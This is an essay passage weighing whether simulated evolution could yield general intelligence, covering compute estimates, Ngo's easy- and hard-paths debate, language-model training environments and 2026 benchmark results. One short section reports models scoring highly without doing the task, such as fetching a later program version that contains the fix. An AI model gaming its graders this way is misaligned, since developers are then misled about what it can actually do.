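1. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, the total would be 10²⁴.
2. Adding other animals raises this to perhaps 10²⁵ neurons.
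3. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. Cruder models could take as little as one, and very detailed ones about 10¹⁰.
4. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running everything a billion (10⁹) times faster than life.

These figures give 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ operations per second at the high end and 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ at the low end. Shulman and Bostrom give 10³¹ for the low end, a thousand times less than their inputs imply. The fastest computer at the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. Computing power was then growing tenfold every 6.7 years, so a century of growth at that rate would multiply it by about 10¹⁵, only just reaching 10³¹.

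Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in her 2020 report on AI timelines. The report used biology to guess how much computation human-level AI might need, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that she averaged several such guesses, or "anchors". For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor had about as much brain activity as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her figure for all of them together, which is 10²⁵ operations per second. That works out at 10⁴ per worm. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, it comes to 10⁴¹ operations, the figure that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, also gives for the anchor. (A billion years is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but a factor of three hardly matters here.)

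The research institute Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a large language model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, among the largest published estimates for a single model. Cotra's figure is about 200 trillion times higher. If the computation used in the largest training run quadrupled every year, it would reach Cotra's figure in about 24 years.

The gap is far larger for the simulations described so far. In the Harvard team's largest ocean world, about 63,000 sighted agents lived through 2 million steps. Each agent's network had 25,000 weights and performed two operations per weight at each step, for a total of about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations in a run. The table converts all the estimates to total operations.

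| What the estimate covers | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Agents' networks in one large Harvard run | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| All nervous systems, Shulman and Bostrom's published range | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| All nervous systems, Cotra | 10⁴¹ |

By this measure, the Harvard team's run covered less than a trillionth of a trillionth of what nature did, so the failure of such a run to evolve intelligence is no evidence against the evolutionary argument. Yaeger's thought experiment with a million large-brained organisms in Polyworld would also have covered far less than nature did.

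### What the estimates leave out

The most important omission is the animals' environment. Sempere objects that natural evolution took place in an existing physical environment, while a program has to calculate one. Cotra allows 10,000 operations per second for a worm's brain, and calculating the soil, water, chemicals and other worms around it could easily take more. If simulating the environment took 10¹¹ operations per second for each worm, about the work of a modest graphics chip, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁸ operations.

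*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects several estimates that include the environment. Ege Erdil's estimate, based on thermodynamics, raises the total to 10⁴⁵. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule raises it to 10⁶⁰. Erdil also suggests adding up to six orders of magnitude for the selection effect, since evolution on a typical planet may need more attempts than it did here.

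There are equally strong reasons to think that the estimates are too high. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the continuing competition between parasites and immune systems. A larger brain also uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often worked against it, as Heesom-Green and colleagues' size penalty did. Mutations that had already proved lethal countless times also kept recurring.

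An experimenter could avoid much of this waste by testing intelligence directly, with a series of gradually harder problems. A test might take seconds instead of a whole simulated life, and an abstract world could replace the physical one. Shulman and Bostrom think such savings could be 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and they found no basis for choosing among these numbers. Savings of 5 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's 10⁴¹ to 10³⁶, which is still far out of reach, while savings of 25 would reduce it to 10¹⁶, which an ordinary computer could manage in a day.

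Other results make the optimistic end of the estimates doubtful. Experimenters who selected directly for an ability often got something else, like Sims's falling creatures, and a simple score can mislead the search. To reduce the computation by 25 orders of magnitude, they would have to know which parts of the natural environment mattered. The computing estimates therefore don't settle whether the route is practical, because the uncertainty about the environment and efficiency is larger than the gap they were meant to measure.

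### Will people design the learning algorithm instead?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes argues that the comparison with evolution is misleading even if computing power is sufficient. In that comparison, an automatic "outer" search produces an "inner" algorithm, the brain, which then learns and thinks by itself, and nobody has to understand how it works. Byrnes instead expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves. He prefers to compare the genome to the program that engineers write, a lifetime of learning to training, and evolution to the engineers themselves.

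He points out that people invented aeroplanes by studying birds and aerodynamics, then building things and correcting them, rather than by breeding flying machines. In his view, automatic search is best for algorithms that are very complicated but quick to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. He thinks it is less suited to learning algorithms, because they take a long time to test and rest on a few simple principles, which people can discover.

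His strongest point is probably about the length of the test. A mind that starts from nothing might need months to learn enough about the world to show whether its learning algorithm works well. If each life took a month, ten years would allow only 120 generations. Keeping the best of 1,000 individuals supplies at most about ten bits of information per generation (2¹⁰ is 1,024), or 1,200 bits in all. That is enough to adjust some settings in a human-written program, but very little for designing a brain. Miconi could run far more generations because each life was only a short series of trials.

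Byrnes adds that an evolved algorithm might run slowly. For example, if the algorithm needed to sort a list, evolution would have to build the sorting from whatever operations were available in the network, while a programmer could use an efficient method directly.

In the discussion below Byrnes's post, one critic cited *AutoML-Zero* and *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* as cases in which search had found learning algorithms. Byrnes answered that the second search covered at most 2¹⁰⁴ possibilities inside a large program that people had written, and that its designers had made sure a good known method was among them. Chalmers had conceded much the same about the delta rule. Byrnes's answer is weaker against the larger *AutoML-Zero* search, which began with empty programs, but the algorithms it found were still far simpler than a brain.

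Another critic questioned the comparison with aeroplanes, because machine learning already depends on huge automatic searches and aviation never did. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, acquired in-context learning through such a search, without anyone writing a procedure for it. The transformers of Kirsch, Raventós and their colleagues later did the same. Byrnes accepts that this is learning of a sort, but doubts that a model with fixed weights can keep building new knowledge on old without limit.

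The same critic expected the loss of speed to be less than tenfold, because researchers can choose a type of network that suits their hardware. The critic thought slow progress in this area might have raised the computation needed from about 10²⁸ to 10³³ operations, which is still 100 million times less than Cotra's evolution anchor. These were rough guesses in a comment, but the critic took Byrnes's evidence seriously and still expected the automatic approach to work.

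Byrnes's objection is about what engineers are likely to do, so it counts mainly against the forecast that evolutionary algorithms will produce general intelligence. Evolutionary algorithms could still be capable of producing a general learner even if people design the first one. Byrnes also allows that automatic searches will probably tune parts of a human design.

Byrnes thinks that whether a good learning algorithm leads to general intelligence also depends on its size, its rewards and its environment. He notes that early humans had little reason to share ideas when nobody was listening, or to listen when nobody was sharing them. An AI system can instead start with a whole culture to learn from. But a designed learner would still need a suitable environment, which Richard Ngo has suggested could be a separate bottleneck.

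## How many environments would produce general intelligence?

In 2020, Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, suggested that forecasters, who mostly watched computing power and algorithms, were neglecting the environments in which AI systems learn. He contrasted the easy paths hypothesis, that many environments would lead a capable learning system to general intelligence, with the hard paths hypothesis, that few would. Under the hard paths hypothesis, most systems in other environments would get stuck with narrow, specialised skills, even if the environment was complex and combined many tasks.

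The share of environments that lead to general intelligence could decide whether evolving it is practical. Suppose researchers picked demanding environments at random and ran evolution in each. If one in ten led to general intelligence, 22 attempts would give them a 90% chance of at least one success. If only one in 10,000 did, they would need about 23,000 attempts. If each attempt took 12 days, the length of Enhanced POET's long run, 22 attempts run one after another would take about nine months, and 23,000 would take about 750 years. Researchers wouldn't pick at random, but nobody knows how much better their choices would be.

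### An advantage and a way to reach it

An environment can fail to produce general intelligence because general intelligence brings no advantage there. Polyworld's joggers, for example, would have gained little from being far cleverer. It can also fail because general intelligence would bring an advantage but can't be reached through small improvements. A similar problem arose in the T-maze, where selection removed agents that had only partly evolved the ability to learn.

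Ngo described both problems in terms of a landscape, asking how far generally intelligent networks stand above all the others and whether the slopes usually lead towards them. An easy path requires favourable answers to both questions. The second answer also depends on the search method, since a perfect method would find the highest point however rough the ground was. Ngo assumed methods similar to today's gradient descent, and networks with little built-in knowledge, whose abilities would come mainly from training.

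Researchers could test separately whether a simulated world rewards general learning and whether evolution can produce it there. They could write a good general learner by hand and release a few copies into an evolved population. If the copies died out, the benefits of general learning in that world would not outweigh its disadvantages. If the copies took over but no such learner ever evolved there, the world would reward general learning but evolution would have no way to reach it.

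### Games that narrow programs mastered

Ngo's main evidence for hard paths comes from the history of AI. People once regarded chess as a hallmark of intelligence, and it seemed plausible that a machine able to beat the best players would be intelligent in other ways too. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. Later programs that mastered Go and the video game StarCraft were just as narrow.

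Ngo attributed this to training, which adjusts a network according to its score on particular tasks. A large network can score well by memorising the answers, even random ones, and the score does not reward solutions that would also work on very different tasks. Developers can add tasks, but never close to the full range that a general intelligence should handle. They can also penalise complicated solutions, which discourages memorising. Ngo expected this to help, but thought nobody knew whether it could produce the kind of generality that lets people do mathematics, which they did not evolve to do.

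Game-playing programs are good evidence that playing these games well does not require general intelligence. They are weaker evidence about other environments, because the games are a small and unusual sample, with fixed rules and a clear winner. Deep Blue was a search program that people wrote for chess, so it could not have become general whatever the task rewarded. Still, some suspicion is justified when someone claims to have found a task that only a general intelligence could do, because earlier researchers wrongly believed this about their own tasks.

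### Other animals with human-sized brains

Few animal lineages became highly intelligent, and only one developed science. One commenter on Ngo's essay took this to be the argument, citing elephants, which are social and long-lived, have huge brains and can handle objects, yet never reached human intelligence. Ngo replied that this fact alone shows little, because of observation selection effects.

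He relied instead on a thought experiment in which an animal species gets as many neurons as a human has, without its brain becoming heavier or using more energy. Its body stays the same while its brain evolves for about a hundred million years. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should become able to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws under these conditions.

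Ngo expected that most animals wouldn't develop general intelligence. They would use the extra neurons for narrow skills that suited their way of life. Many animals are too solitary to benefit much from communication, and many have bodies that can't use complex tools. Others might soon become so good at exploiting their prey that more intelligence wouldn't help them.

Human ancestors may have had an unusual combination of advantages. Ngo lists ten candidates, including large groups, cooked meat, coordinated hunting, a long childhood, teaching, dexterous fingers and a flexible voice. If all ten were necessary, and each independently occurred in half of all environments, only one environment in 1,024 would have them all. An experimenter could supply them deliberately, but would have to know which ones mattered, and some would be difficult to simulate. Even the best video games of 2020 did not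 let players handle objects nearly as freely as a hand can.

The thought experiment is only as reliable as Ngo's guess about its outcome, and he acknowledged that selection effects also weaken it. One condition he said other animals may share with people is DNA's limited storage capacity, which may have kept them all from inheriting a separate solution to every problem. This idea is plausible because, in both the experiments with Chalmers's tasks and those with the box of lights and levers, general learning did better when a genome had little room for stored answers.

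### Were environments holding research back?

The writer Gwern Branwen objected that a shortage of environments was not what limited AI research at the time, and doubted that many researchers would call it their biggest problem. Nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good Go simulator. Researchers still had trouble with some existing Atari games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, and more games would not have helped. OpenAI's Universe, a large collection of games and web tasks, had failed despite its size. GPT-3's developers had so much text that they didn't use all of it even once.

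Ngo largely accepted this as a description of 2020, but said his claim was about the coming decades. He also thought progress on existing tasks was the wrong measure, because better environments might have brought researchers much closer to general intelligence. As a test, he proposed asking whether anyone in the field would know what to train if they had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future.

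Gwern and Ngo can both be right, because a laboratory may have more tasks than it can solve and still lack one that would lead to general intelligence. In the ecological simulations, for example, the designers could make worlds as large as their computers allowed but could not say which would reward learning.

### A poor task or a poor network?

A trained system may lack an ability because the task did not require it or because the network was incapable of it. GPT-3 had learned a great deal but seemed to reason badly, and Byrnes and Ngo disagreed about which explanation applied.

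Byrnes blamed the architecture. He thought that reasoning required an algorithm that builds and tests explanations while it runs, and that no transformer, however large, would do this. He thought a better architecture trained on the same text might become generally intelligent. Ngo and the AI researcher Rohin Shah thought that abilities came mainly from training. In their view, if a powerful network could predict text well without reasoning, the task probably did not require it, and a different network would not learn it from that task either. Shah added that larger transformers might yet learn to reason from text alone.

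A single failure does not show whether the task or the network was inadequate. To find out, researchers have to change one and keep the other. POET changed the task and kept the network, and its success showed that the network had been adequate. In the Harvard simulations, the agents had no memory, and no landscape could have given them one.

### Predicting what people wrote

Language models have since provided a larger test. In their basic training task, the model reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. If it gave the actual next piece probability p, its error is −log₂ p, so a probability of 1/2 means an error of 1 bit and 1/1,024 means 10 bits. This error doesn't directly measure knowledge of geography or arithmetic, but a model without that knowledge will predict badly what follows "the capital of Kenya is"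 or "37 × 12 =".

The supply of text also discouraged memorising. The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that almost every newly collected web page contained something new, from an unfamiliar typo to a fact about the world. A network that keeps seeing new data gains less by storing answers. Similarly, the transformers in the task-diversity experiments became general learners once they had too many tasks to memorise.

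Shah had considered hard paths one of the main reasons to expect general AI later than many of his colleagues did. The generality of GPT-3 persuaded him that it was more likely that designing the environment would not be very difficult, and Ngo agreed that it was evidence for this.

Developers later chose their text more carefully and added a second stage of training, reinforcement learning. Beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they applied it to mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, then to many other kinds of task. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes that model to work on pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from text), reinforcement learning and alignment. The most general AI systems of 2026 therefore came from human text and a large collection of tasks, not from evolution in a simulated world.

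In this history, reasoning improved without the new kind of network that Byrnes had expected to be necessary, which favours Ngo and Shah over Byrnes on this point. According to Vedder, architecture has mostly played a minor part since GPT-2 in 2019, while training objectives, data and scale have changed a great deal. Reasoning improved as these changed, but scale and tasks changed together, so the history does not show how much each contributed.

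### A simple objective or a very unusual environment

Language models can be read as evidence that many environments would produce general intelligence. Their training objective, predicting the next word, is very simple, and they learn from a haphazard collection of web pages that nobody assembled to produce intelligence. If broad ability can come from this training, it might come from many other rich environments too.

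On the other reading, the objective was simple but the environment was highly unusual. Human text contains the results of thousands of years of observation, argument and calculation by people who were already generally intelligent. A network that learns to predict a proof is trained on steps that someone has already found and others thought worth copying. Simulated evolution would have to find such steps without help, and would also need a language to record them in. A system trained on text has a language from the start, an advantage that Byrnes pointed out and Ngo then added to his essay.

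The reinforcement learning stage also depends on what the model learned from text. It has nothing to strengthen if every attempt at a task fails. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If a network with random weights succeeded once in a million attempts, the chance would be 0.006%. Learning from text can therefore make a task easy to learn by reinforcement when it would be hopeless for a network starting from random weights.

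The second reading seems more relevant to evolution, though the two are compatible. To help distinguish between them, researchers could train the same kind of network, with the same amount of computation, on rich records that people did not compose, such as weather measurements or animal movements. If the network then learned unfamiliar tasks quickly, rich data in general would be enough. If only human text had this effect, the human contribution would be essential.

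### The market for training environments

By 2026 the situation Gwern described had changed. Around the start of that year, a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI published Barber and Denain's survey of the new industry that builds environments for language models. They collected the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups in that industry, and concluded that creating tasks and environments had become "a key bottleneck" for improving the models.

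A typical environment is a copy of an office program, a website or a programmer's workspace. Each task consists of an instruction and an automatic grader. For example, a model might have to build a table of revenue by region from a spreadsheet, and the grader compares the result with a correct one. People whom Barber and Denain interviewed said a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A company that makes such tasks estimated that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computation per task during training, so a badly made task can waste more money on computation than it cost to buy. According to a September 2025 press report, Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year.

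Several of the difficulties also occur in neuroevolution. The interviewees' main concern was that models get high scores without doing the task, as Sims's falling creatures did. A model asked to fix a program may look up a later version that already contains the fix. Tasks also have to match the model's current ability, as in XLand. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3% at the start, and one suggested discarding a task once the rate reached about 70%.

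Some of these reports come from people who sell environments and have an interest in calling them scarce. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute the major recent gains to the growing amount of computation that laboratories use for reinforcement learning. But more computation is of little use without good tasks to train on, so their explanation is compatible with these reports.

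The shortage confirms Ngo's expectation that environments would become a constraint, but it is only weak evidence for hard paths, because the laboratories want many reliable tasks in work that customers pay for, not a rare environment that would make a narrow system general. The kinds of tasks they have to buy may be more informative. If a model needs practice in one office program after another, it may be accumulating separate skills, like the switcher with its stored list of behaviours. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but do not transfer as well to other abilities. But a model may already be able to use an unfamiliar program and need practice only to become reliable.

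### How general are the systems of 2026?

The argument so far assumes that these systems are general, which some people deny. In the 2022 podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Daniel Filan asked Ngo what "general" means, and Ngo distinguished three abilities: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from very little experience, and acting coherently over long periods. A narrow system can rely on memorised rules of thumb, but memorising is less useful for each of these abilities.

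The best recent evidence about fast learning comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all the games. The score also depends on how many actions the player uses, so it measures learning as well as eventual success. This makes ARC-AGI-3 close to a test of learning within a lifetime.

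ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published its results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main scores: 62.7% with the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's own methods for managing long conversations. The standard score is the one to compare with other models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in the standard setup. The rise within the standard setup, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

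The higher score is still informative about what the model can do. In OpenAI's setup, Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. That setup preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, whereas the standard one preserved only the notes the model chose to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores to the lack of such memory. A network can therefore fail because of the setup around it, a possibility neither side had considered in the dispute about GPT-3.

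ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. Unlike the real world, the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. Laboratories also keep most of their training tasks secret, so outsiders can't tell how closely some of them resemble the test.

Others object that the abilities are too uneven. The business professor Ethan Mollick calls such systems "jagged" because they outperform people in some fields and are unreliable in others. An October 2026 opinion article in Entrepreneur, *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, cites him to dispute Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that general AI has arrived. It also cites a stricter standard, under which a system is general only when people can trust its work without checking it. Many people would fail that standard too, so Mollick's objection is more useful.

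A robot test from November shows the unevenness. Nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid by writing code, and each had five practice runs per task before it faced unfamiliar scenes. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks for navigating a warehouse. But they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into a washing machine. The main difficulty was grasping, a skill people seldom put into words.

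We would expect this pattern if generality extended about as far as the human record does, but newer models are pushing the limits outward. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 71.0 points out of 100, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 46.1. OpenAI launched the newer model on 17 November, less than three months after its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Performance also depends on the controls. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, Astra stood bottles upright five times out of ten, then ten out of ten with better control software and no change to the model. So the dishwasher results do not show that language models are incapable of such work.

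### Observations that would favour each view

The best evidence for the easy paths hypothesis would be similar general abilities arising in very different environments. Suppose researchers evolved networks with memory and changeable connections in ten unrelated simulated worlds, and the networks from most of those worlds could learn tasks from the other nine. That would be strong evidence, even if the tasks were simple. For language models, the corresponding evidence would be broad transfer, for example if training in mathematics and programming also made a model much better at handling objects.

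The hard paths hypothesis would be more plausible if the ten populations settled into ten narrow ways of life, and still did so when the researchers gave them more space, time and neurons. It would also be more plausible if small changes to a successful world, such as a more regular food supply, stopped learning from evolving. Evidence from language models would support the hypothesis if every new field continued to need its own environments and if skills from one field seldom helped in another.

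None of the experiments so far comes close to the test with ten worlds. Most ecological simulations have used a single kind of world, and several excluded memory or learning by design. Their narrow results fit the hard paths hypothesis, but we would also expect them if the easy paths hypothesis were true, because the agents were too limited or the runs too short.

### Why text does not settle the question for evolution

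The success of language models shows that artificial neural networks can represent a very wide range of abilities, so a shortage of suitable networks is a less likely obstacle to evolving general intelligence than it seemed in 1990. It does not show whether selection could find such networks without human help.

Text provides far more feedback than survival does. A 1,000-word document gives a model roughly 1,000 predictions to correct, while a whole life in an ecological simulation yields a single number, the count of offspring. Evolution could also use text, and Sarkar and colleagues used evolution to train a small language model on it, but that model still learned from human writing.

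An evolving population with no human data starts without language, culture or examples of reasoning. It would have to pass through stages in which a little memory, communication or planning already helped its members survive. A language model never had to survive with only the beginnings of these abilities, so its success is no evidence that they would help an evolving population survive.
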